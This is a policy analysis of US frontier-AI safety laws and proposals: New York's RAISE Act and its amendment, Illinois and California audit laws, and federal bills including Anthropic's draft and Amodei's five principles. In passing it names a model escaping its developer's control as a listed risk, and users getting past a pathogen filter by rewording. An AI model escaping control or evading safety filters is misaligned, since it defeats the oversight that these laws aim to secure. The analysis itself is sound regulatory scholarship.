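The bill covered companies that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. It defined these models using SB 1047's computing and cost thresholds, but also included models made by distillation if the computing cost more than $5 million. Distillation means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Including these models partly addressed Newsom's complaint that cheap models can be dangerous, because a large developer couldn't avoid the ban by distilling a dangerous model into a smaller one.

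The ban did not cover training, and developers had to meet their other main duties, such as writing a safety protocol, only before deployment. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required protection against theft before training began. The first draft of New York's bill, which the State Senate published in March 2025, included harm caused by a developer's "creation" of a model in its definition of critical harm. Lawmakers deleted that word before the June vote, which made it harder to argue that training alone could cause a critical harm.

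### How the wording differed from SB 1047

Both bans applied only to unreasonable risks. SB 1047's ban applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, while New York's applied if deploying the model would create such a risk.

If a competitor had already released a model that could coach a biology graduate through making a pathogen, a second company with an equally dangerous model could have argued that its release would create little new risk, since attackers could use the first model. SB 1047 left some room for this argument, but New York's wording made it easier to make.

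New York also set three conditions for counting harm inflicted by a person who misused a model. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm. The person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities. And the harm had to be something that a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced.

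Under the last condition, harm might not have counted if no reasonable measure could have made the model safe, even though that is the kind of model a developer most needs to withhold. A court could probably have avoided this result by treating the decision to withhold a model as a security measure.

Like SB 1047, the bill covered internal deployment, because its definition of "deploy" included a company's own use of a model. It made exceptions for training, developing or evaluating the model, for using it to evaluate other frontier models, and for complying with the law. A company could therefore have used a dangerous model to test its successor, but apparently not to write the successor's training software.

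### Who would have judged the risk

As under SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk first. If the Attorney General disagreed, she could have asked a court for an injunction or a fine.

The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the Attorney General "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as unreasonable. The objection overstates her power, since she would have had to persuade a judge. But she would have chosen which companies to sue, and a company might have delayed a release just to avoid a lawsuit.

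The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require the violation to cause harm or an imminent threat before the state could seek a fine. However, SB 1047's maximum fines would have grown with the cost of the model. For a first violation involving a model with $1 billion in computing costs, California could have sought up to $100 million and New York up to $10 million.

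As in California, the injunction was the greater threat, but it depended on the state learning of a problem early. A developer had to send the state a redacted safety protocol before deployment and provide a fuller copy on request. It also had to keep detailed test records but did not have to send them to anyone. The Attorney General could therefore have read what a company planned to do without knowing that its safeguards had failed a test.

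### Signing first and amending later

New York governors often sign a bill on the condition that legislators amend it afterward. Legislative leaders then introduce a second bill, called a chapter amendment, with the agreed changes. No law requires the legislature to make those changes, but MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) reported that no legislature had broken such a deal. Governor Hochul had used chapter amendments for roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her.

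The RAISE Act did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul until December, nearly six months after it passed. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that she had proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied. She signed the original text on December 19, and lawmakers agreed to make her changes the following year. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she approved the bill on the condition that lawmakers formally pass those changes.

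Legislators introduced the chapter amendment on January 6, 2026, and the Assembly, the second house to vote, passed it on March 11. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, the amendment reached the governor on March 20, and she signed it on March 27.

### Whether the ban was ever in force

The original Act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law. Counting from December 19, that was March 19, 2026, a date the law firm Alston & Bird also gave. The amendment postponed the start to January 1, 2027, but Hochul signed it eight days after the original date.

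On a literal reading, New York had a ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models from March 19 until March 27, 2026. For the three months before that, the ban was enacted but not yet in effect. The ban cannot take effect again in January, because the amendment repeals the original article on its postponed start date. In the state's online code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) already lists the new article's sections in place of the original ones.

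In theory, the Attorney General might have a claim against a company that deployed a dangerous model during those eight days. The company would reply that both houses had already voted to postpone the Act. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a detailed comparison of the two versions by the law firm Cooley, does not mention the gap, and a lawsuit over it seems very unlikely.

### What the amendment changed

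The amended text, also published by the New York State Senate, copies most of its definitions and duties from SB 53. The table compares the amended text with the version that passed in June 2025.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
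| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Those promised in the company's own framework |
| Company's own use of a model | Counts as deployment | Covered by the framework, with regular risk summaries to the state |
| Report at release | None | Public transparency report, including summaries of risk assessments |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
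| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunction | Available | Not provided |

Cooley also lists an annual outside audit and protections for employees among the provisions that the amendment removed, but neither appears in the text that passed in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the bill required audits when Gounardes and Bores introduced it, but that lawmakers deleted them before the final vote. The deal with Hochul therefore removed the ban and lowered the penalties, but it did not remove the audit.

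Removing the ban matters most when a company's framework promises only to review safeguards before release. If the review showed that they were inadequate for a dangerous model, the June text would have let the Attorney General ask a judge to block the release. Under the amended law, as under SB 53, the company can probably release the model anyway, as long as it follows the rest of its framework and publishes an honest summary.

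The amendment also narrowed the incidents that companies must report. The original Act covered the theft of a model's weights, or a critical failure of the controls on a model, if the event provided clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the new text, as in California, a theft counts only if it results in death, injury or a catastrophe, so a company may have nothing to report until someone has been hurt. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting, which is much shorter than California's 15 days.

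The amended law may be stricter than SB 53 in one respect. It requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each of the ten required subjects, whereas SB 53 requires a description of how the company approaches them. If a company wrote that it would manage internal risks "case by case", New York would have a better argument than California that the framework did not comply.

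A company that breaks its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, as in California, and up to $3 million for each later one. Even the smallest company with this duty takes in $3 million in just over two days. The law preserves remedies under other laws, so New York's Attorney General could seek an injunction under one of them, as Bonta is attempting in California.

### The arguments over removing the ban

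Hochul gave her reasons in a memorandum when she signed the original Act. She wrote that the Act would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She called the changes she had negotiated "clarifications", but the amendment repealed the entire article, including its central prohibition.

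The Disruptive Competition Project, a blog run by a technology trade association, had similarly objected that the bill required safeguards "without any criteria for what an appropriate safeguard is". Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* also noted that the Act did not quantify the degree of risk that would be unreasonable.

They were right that the text was vague. SB 1047 listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, but New York's bill had no such list.

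The legislature could have made the ban more specific instead of removing it. It could have listed factors for a court to consider, or asked a regulator to define appropriate safeguards. The same amendment created an office with the power to write regulations, which would have been a natural choice to write that definition. Removing the ban also did not make the standard for adequate safeguards clearer, because the amended law leaves it to each company.

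Matching California is a better reason for the change. A company can now use much the same framework in both states, and a New York judge will not have to decide under the Act whether a model used across the country is too dangerous to release. Even so, Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* called the result "another unique state standard", partly because of the 72-hour deadline.

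Gounardes had argued for the original bill by comparing AI models to cars. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), he said that no parent would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags, so companies should not offer powerful AI without basic safeguards. He said the bill would ensure "no one has an incentive to cut corners or put profits over safety".

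His comparison fits the June text better than the amended law. Carmakers have to install seatbelts whether or not they have promised to. The ban would also have applied to a company that had promised nothing. Under the amended law, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

The sponsors nevertheless presented the signing as a victory. Their statement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), said the Act set "a new floor for AI safety" and that they had won despite millions of dollars in lobbying by large technology companies. They had limited bargaining power because Hochul could have vetoed the bill. The signed Act gave the state a framework it could enforce, which was a real gain over having no law but much less than the legislature had voted for in June.

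### Whether the new office could judge safeguards

The amendment created an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers in New York. The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, and can share both with the Attorney General and other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange such confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

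DIGIT can also adopt regulations to implement the Act. Cooley notes that SB 53 gives no similar power to the agency that administers it. The Act specifically allows DIGIT to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks or provide more information after an incident.

The office could use this power to make frameworks easier to enforce. For example, it might specify that describing safeguards "in detail" means stating how many hours of testing a filter must withstand before release, and what the company will do if testers defeat it. The company would still choose the number of hours, but the Attorney General could penalize it for releasing the model before the filter had withstood that much testing.

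A regulation that set the number itself would be much harder to defend. The Act requires companies to have a framework and follow it, and the additional requirements it mentions all concern information. If DIGIT prohibited releases without a particular safeguard, a company could argue, probably successfully, that the office was restoring a ban the legislature had deliberately repealed.

Registration is another possible route to stopping a developer. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of DIGIT's costs. This is the only part of the amended Act that directly prohibits developing a model, but the prohibition does not depend on whether the model is safe. The statement must identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts, and the Act gives DIGIT no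 express power to reject a complete statement because the company's safeguards are weak.

The Act says the statement must contain all the information DIGIT requires, so DIGIT might ask each company to describe its main safeguards. A company must renew its statement after any material change to the information in it, so one that weakened a safeguard would then have to tell DIGIT. That would be useful to a regulator, but the company could still weaken the safeguard.

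The penalties for failing to register are also small. After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, and can collect any payment the company owes. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1,000 a minute. The Attorney General might also treat a missing statement as a failure to transmit a required document, which carries the higher fines.

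DIGIT can therefore examine a company's safeguards and may be able to make the company describe them more precisely. But if DIGIT concludes that the safeguards are inadequate, it cannot order the company to stop. It can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who would have to show that the company had failed to follow its framework, misled the public or violated some other duty.

### Preparations for January 2027

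New York has opened an online portal where large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by January 1, 2027. A state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce the requirement against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. On November 17, the Attorney General announced a unit dedicated to enforcing AI laws, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

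The DFS has also set a timetable for the summaries of risks from internal use. They are due within 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, unless the office agrees to another schedule. A company that identified a serious internal risk in early January could therefore wait until April 30 to send the summary, and by then it might have used the model for almost four months.

On November 10, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a public university. The Paypers reports that the center will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. It brings together about 80 experts and will use computers belonging to Empire AI, a consortium with public and private funding, according to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026).

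Hochul said the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word". But the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, and the RAISE Act will not give it access to unreleased models. Its researchers might show that a company's safeguards are weak, but probably only after customers have started using the model.

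## Illinois and California: outside audits of developers

In 2026, Illinois became the first state to require frontier developers to hire an auditor who can read their confidential records, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Such an auditor could learn much more than New York's new center, which will have to study AI companies from the outside. Lawmakers in California and New York had removed audit requirements from SB 53 and the RAISE Act before passing them.

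The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. On September 9, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire them. The lawyer Jonathan Tam notes that several bills in Congress would also require independent audits, but that none has become law.

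### Following a framework and having a good one

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its safety framework (compliance) or whether the safeguards in the framework are good enough (adequacy).

Suppose a company's framework promises a filter that blocks any question that names a dangerous pathogen. The company installs the filter, keeps it running and documents everything, but users can get around it by describing the pathogen instead. The company passes a compliance audit because it did what it promised, but it fails an adequacy audit because its model still helps people make weapons.

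A company can also break its framework and still have excellent safeguards. This could be true of a company that promised 200 hours of outside testing but released its model after 190 hours in which nobody defeated the filters.

An auditor can check compliance mostly by reading the framework, examining test records and interviewing staff. To check adequacy, the auditor has to attack the filter or judge someone else's attack, and decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. The table shows how the three laws differ.

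| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| What does the audit test? | Compliance with the law's main duties, including the company's own framework | The controls a company needs to comply with state law | The law sets no test, but verifiers must be able to assess a model's risks |
| Who receives the results? | The public and the state, with redactions | The company | Not specified |
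| Can a bad result stop training or release? | No | No | No |

### What the Illinois auditor examines

Illinois copied most of its law from California and New York. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says the three laws appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set", to which Illinois adds the audits.

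The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition of a large frontier developer as SB 53. Each such developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first meets the definition, whichever is later. The duty to have a framework also begins on January 1, 2028, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives January 1, 2027, as the law's general effective date. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first public reports may not appear until 2029.

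The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which contains most of the duties copied from SB 53. These include following the framework, reviewing it every year, publishing a report with each new model and sending summaries of risks from internal use to the state. The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check it directly.

The auditor's report must cover three main subjects:

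- whether the company has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improving compliance
- the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out its framework.

The word "substantially" leaves some room for judgment. An auditor might decide that a company that completed 190 of its promised 200 hours had substantially complied, but could hardly say the same of a company that stopped after 50.

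This is a compliance test, but the auditor may sometimes have to consider whether safeguards are adequate, because the section also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company with the pathogen filter announced that its safeguards reliably prevented weapons misuse, the auditor would have to ask whether the announcement was misleading. The company could avoid this scrutiny by claiming less, and the Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

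A framework must also describe how the company reviews, before release, whether its safeguards are adequate. An auditor can check whether the company carried out the review it promised, but the Act does not require the auditor to repeat the review or agree with its conclusion.

A company may comply with a federal law instead if the state's emergency management agency has designated that law as a substitute. The agency can designate a federal law only if the law requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

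### Independence and access in Illinois

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

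The developer chooses the auditor, and no state official has to approve the choice. The Act does not require a developer to change auditors after a certain number of years, and it has no specific rule against an auditor's employees taking jobs at a developer they have just audited.

The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company may restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These restrictions are reasonable for documents that could help someone build a weapon or steal a model, though a company could also use them to slow an audit.

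It is less clear whether "materials" includes the model itself. A company could argue that an auditor needs only the records of earlier tests to check compliance. If that argument succeeded, the auditor could confirm that the company had tested its filter as promised but could not try to defeat the filter.

### What follows an adverse finding

Suppose a company releases a model in March 2028 after completing 50 of the 200 hours of testing it promised, and an auditor reports this in December. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. By that deadline, customers may have been using the model for ten months.

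The Act does not require the company to withdraw the model, pause training or correct the fault. The auditor can recommend changes but cannot order them. Illinois could penalize a company that promised in its framework to suspend a release until it had fixed whatever an auditor found and then broke that promise, but the Act does not require companies to make such a promise.

The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, the same as in New York. An adverse report is evidence of a violation but carries no penalty of its own. The Act does not provide for injunctions, although it preserves remedies under other laws.

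A company that skips the audit faces the same maximum penalties. If it expected a damning report, it might rather pay $1 million than publish it. Skipping the audit would attract attention from officials and journalists, but the fine alone is a weak deterrent.

The European Commission can order a company to take a model off the market, but none of the three state laws gives an official that power. The GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests that the state laws make American regulation more like the EU's AI Act, which may be true of their paperwork requirements.

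### California's verifiers and registered auditors

SB 813 creates a state designation, "independent verification organization," for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop the criteria for designation by January 1, 2028. An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. Once designated, it must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence.

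An adequacy audit requires these skills, but SB 813 does not set a level of safety that a model must reach, and it expressly says developers do not have to hire a verifier. An earlier version came closer to setting a test. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it defined audits to include assessments under an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks of compliance with state law. The final definition covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

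The early drafts would also have given developers of certified models an advantage in court. Private organizations approved by the Attorney General would have certified models and withdrawn certification from any that stopped meeting their requirements. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

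Lawmakers removed both the certificates and the presumption. In a lawsuit over harm, a developer's audit under the state's standards is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could cite the audit as a sign of care, while a plaintiff could point to any warnings in it that the developer ignored. The state does not endorse any model by publishing its criteria.

The presumption would have been risky because developers would have had good reason to choose the most lenient verifier. But it was also their main incentive to seek verification. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the resulting system "voluntary", and a company with weak safeguards has little reason to join it.

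AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone must register with the same agency before offering, selling or conducting an audit of a company's controls for complying with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This would presumably cover an audit of whether a company follows the framework required by SB 53.

To register, auditors must describe their services, list the standards they apply and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The law does not require the agency to test their competence before registering them. Registration permits an auditor to work but gives the audited company no legal protection.

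A registered auditor must report to the company on whether it has followed the internal safety standards covered by the audit and, where appropriate, suggest remedies for any deficiencies. The report must also disclose what the auditor could not examine, which makes it harder for a company to restrict access and then present the result as proof that it followed its standards. But the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone except the company, and the company doesn't have to publish it.

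California's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign to the audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the company during the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Earlier drafts would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterward, but under the final text they could start negotiating the day after the audit ends. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy these rules.

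Illinois will start requiring audits a year before California's registry is due to open. An Illinois developer could choose an auditor that California had designated as a verifier, but Illinois does not require this.

### Whether audits are worth having without a halt

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, said in *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, from the Illinois Senate Democrats, that the law was about "putting responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs". An annual audit is poorly suited to preventing any particular release. The better argument for it is that a state can't enforce a framework without learning that a company has broken it.

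In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, outsiders had to rely largely on OpenAI's account of its own tests. An auditor could have read the test records and internal advice and given the Attorney General a second opinion on what the framework required.

Audits might also make frameworks clearer, since an auditor can't easily certify compliance with a promise that nobody can interpret. But audits give developers more reason to make vague promises, so they are more useful if the state requires a minimum level of detail.

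In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations were late and some of its tests were incomplete, which gives some idea of what a compliance audit might find. Anyone could have found the late evaluations by checking dates. The incomplete tests were more important, because they could have made a model look less dangerous than it was, but finding that kind of fault takes expertise in testing models.

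Few organizations are likely to have both that knowledge and experience of formal auditing. Accounting firms know how to audit, while research groups such as METR know how to test models. Illinois allows a firm to contract with outside experts, which should help. The shortage may also be manageable because only a few companies need audits.

However, a small market makes auditors more dependent on each client. An auditor with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Illinois and California prohibit payments that depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. A state agency could prevent this by choosing the auditors and charging developers for them. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act, so it could have paid for audits the same way.

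METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face also raised questions about independence. It used about $400,000 of free credits that OpenAI provided for its models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reposted by McNerney's office. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

The free credits do not show that METR was biased, but a reviewer without OpenAI's help might have needed $400,000 on top of staff costs. The choice of model is a separate concern, because a related model might miss faults that it shares with the one under investigation. METR also investigated a single incident after it happened. Reviewing whether OpenAI had followed its whole framework would have been a different and probably larger task.

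## Federal proposals in the United States: power to block a model

Under the state laws, an official who learns that a developer's safeguards are inadequate usually can't stop the developer. Several federal proposals would create a power to block a model, but Congress had enacted none of them by the end of November 2026. They differ mainly in what someone would have to prove first and whether the block could apply to a model still in training.

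### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and give the department what it needed to test a model, possibly including the weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

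This halt depends on whether a company submits its model for testing, not on whether the model is dangerous. A company that refused could not release even a harmless model until it complied. But if the department's testers found that a model could guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen, the company could apparently still release it, because the bill does not require a model to pass the tests. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

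The fine is much heavier than those in the state laws. A company that left an untested model on the market for 100 days would owe at least $100 million. Under SB 53, it is unclear whether a company that broke its framework for 100 days would owe $1 million or $100 million.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the bill as resembling a national version of SB 53 with a stronger regulator. Both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The bill would require large developers to publish and comply with a framework that covers thresholds for catastrophic risk, the security of model weights and deployment decisions.

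As in California, a company that promised not to release a model without a particular safeguard would have to keep that promise. The difference is that an under secretary of commerce would write rules on the minimum contents of a framework. Those rules might require every company to state when it will hold a model back, which would close the largest gap in SB 53. The under secretary could also adjust the computing threshold, which only the legislature can do in California.

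The largest developers would have to hire outside verifiers to continually assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards. The under secretary would license and oversee these verifiers. A lenient verifier would risk losing its federal license, whereas Illinois lets a developer choose its auditor without the state's approval.

Restrepo describes the under secretary's work as making rules, evaluating incident reports and administering licenses. These tasks would help an official discover that a company's safeguards are weak, but they are different from the power to block a model, which Anthropic's draft bill addresses more directly.

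### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework from June, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed that developers publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators, in addition to the frameworks that California and New York already require.

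The June framework would apply to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test would cover the well-funded start-ups that SB 53's revenue test misses.

The draft would require developers to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each company and its models. The company could pay the evaluators as long as this did not affect their independence.

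An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

To win, the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. This list seems to omit chemical weapons such as nerve agents, which SB 53 covers.

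The figures match those in California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a company's framework must address. No one has to prove that a catastrophe is near to show that the company broke a promise in that framework. Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, the government must prove a risk that meets the figures before it can stop a model.

Suppose an evaluator finishes testing on March 1 and finds that a model can guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen, and that the model's safety filter is easy to defeat. The evaluator must tell the department by March 4. The department's lawyers then have to persuade a judge that mass casualties are imminent. If nobody has tried to misuse the model, the company can reply that an attack is possible but not imminent. The department may not get evidence of a plot until after the plotter has the instructions.

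According to Common Dreams (2026), Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, pointed out that the draft would prevent the government from blocking dangerous models unless catastrophic harm was imminent. He nicknamed the draft the "no one can constrain us in any way as we race to RSI" bill. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. The nickname exaggerates, because the draft lets a court intervene, but the court could easily act too late. A halt that depends on safeguards should apply when they are missing, and a company can lack them for months before any attack is imminent.

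TechSpot instead joked that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths apparently aren't a problem, an objection that could be made to any numerical threshold. Baker Botts adds that no incident the leading companies have recently disclosed caused damage or deaths on the scale the draft requires. A court might still have been able to act, since the test concerns future risk, but Commerce would have struggled to use the attack on Hugging Face to prove that a $1 billion loss was near.

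A reasonable argument for involving a judge is that a court could stop an official who tried to block a model because its developer had angered the president. But a judge could provide the same protection under a lower standard, such as whether the company had the safeguards its model's abilities required.

### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, about six weeks after Politico's report, Amodei outlined what he thought federal legislation should contain. His proposals are considerably stronger than his company's draft. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarizes the five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

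- Developers would assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as for its general release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or outsiders that the government licenses, would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, training or internal use under a clear procedure.
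- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
- The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without meeting the matching standards for safety and security.

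The audits would cover protection against theft as well as the models themselves. Amodei suggested that auditors carry out simulated cyberattacks to see whether they could steal a company's model weights (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

Of these proposals, the fifth principle comes closest to a full halt conditioned on safeguards, and it would give an if-then commitment the force of law. Amodei, quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, says the government would block models that reach thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

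If a half-trained model could already coach a biology graduate through making a pathogen, and a competent criminal gang could steal its weights, the authorities could stop the training run. They would need to show only that the model had crossed the threshold and that the company's security fell short of the standard, not that the gang was planning a theft. The company could presumably resume training once it met the standard.

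The power to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk would cover dangers that nobody foresaw when setting the thresholds. It resembles the European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model, but would clearly extend to training and internal use. It would also share SB 1047's problem of defining which risks are unacceptable.

The fifth principle would hold every American frontier developer to much of the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Congress would still have to choose thresholds that tests can measure, which Anthropic struggled to do for biological weapons.

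On the testing principle, Mowshowitz notes that the major companies already test their models before release, so a legal duty to test adds little unless a bad result has consequences. He also reports that the outside evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI have less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. A statute could define the access evaluators must have and perhaps penalize companies that deny it.

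### Why the essay and the draft don't match

The table compares the main provisions of Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts and TechSpot describe them, with Amodei's principles.

| | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Amodei's principles, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from one of three causes | An unacceptable risk, or a model above a capability threshold without matching safeguards |
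| Decider | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The authorities, under a clear procedure |
| Activity stopped | Release or use | Training, internal use or release |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | States may go further in most areas |

In June, before Anthropic put its draft into legislative language, Amodei argued for more than the draft would require. He compared AI models to airplanes and argued that the government should prevent or reverse the release of any model that fails to meet "high standards of safety". An aircraft maker has to show that its design is safe before it carries passengers, whereas Anthropic's draft would let a company release a model unless the government showed that the model was about to cause a catastrophe.

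Amodei wrote that getting as much of the five principles as possible into law would be one of his top priorities. Bullock praised the essay but did not believe this. In a post that Common Dreams reproduces, he argued that Anthropic had used its influence to support only one federal bill, which did none of the sensible things in the essay. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws, and proposed that someone write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic endorses it.

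Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while other companies and trade groups opposed it, so Bullock goes too far when he claims that everything about Anthropic's lobbying fits a company that wants as little democratic oversight as possible. But he is right that a draft bill is better evidence than an essay of what a company will accept, because a draft has to specify who can stop the company and when. Anthropic could answer him by replacing the imminent-risk test in its draft with Amodei's fifth principle.

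### Anthropic delays its next training run

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The company intended to use the time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

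Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from training and running models to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are to follow, according to Mynavi News. It has begun requiring staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. It is also revising its training data. Small-scale research and development continues. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models.

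This is a real halt to training because of safeguards, and no American statute currently requires one. Amodei said no incident had prompted the halt, and he did not tie it to a capability threshold. Because the halt is voluntary, Anthropic will decide whether its improvements are good enough, and it would face no penalty under its own policy for starting early.

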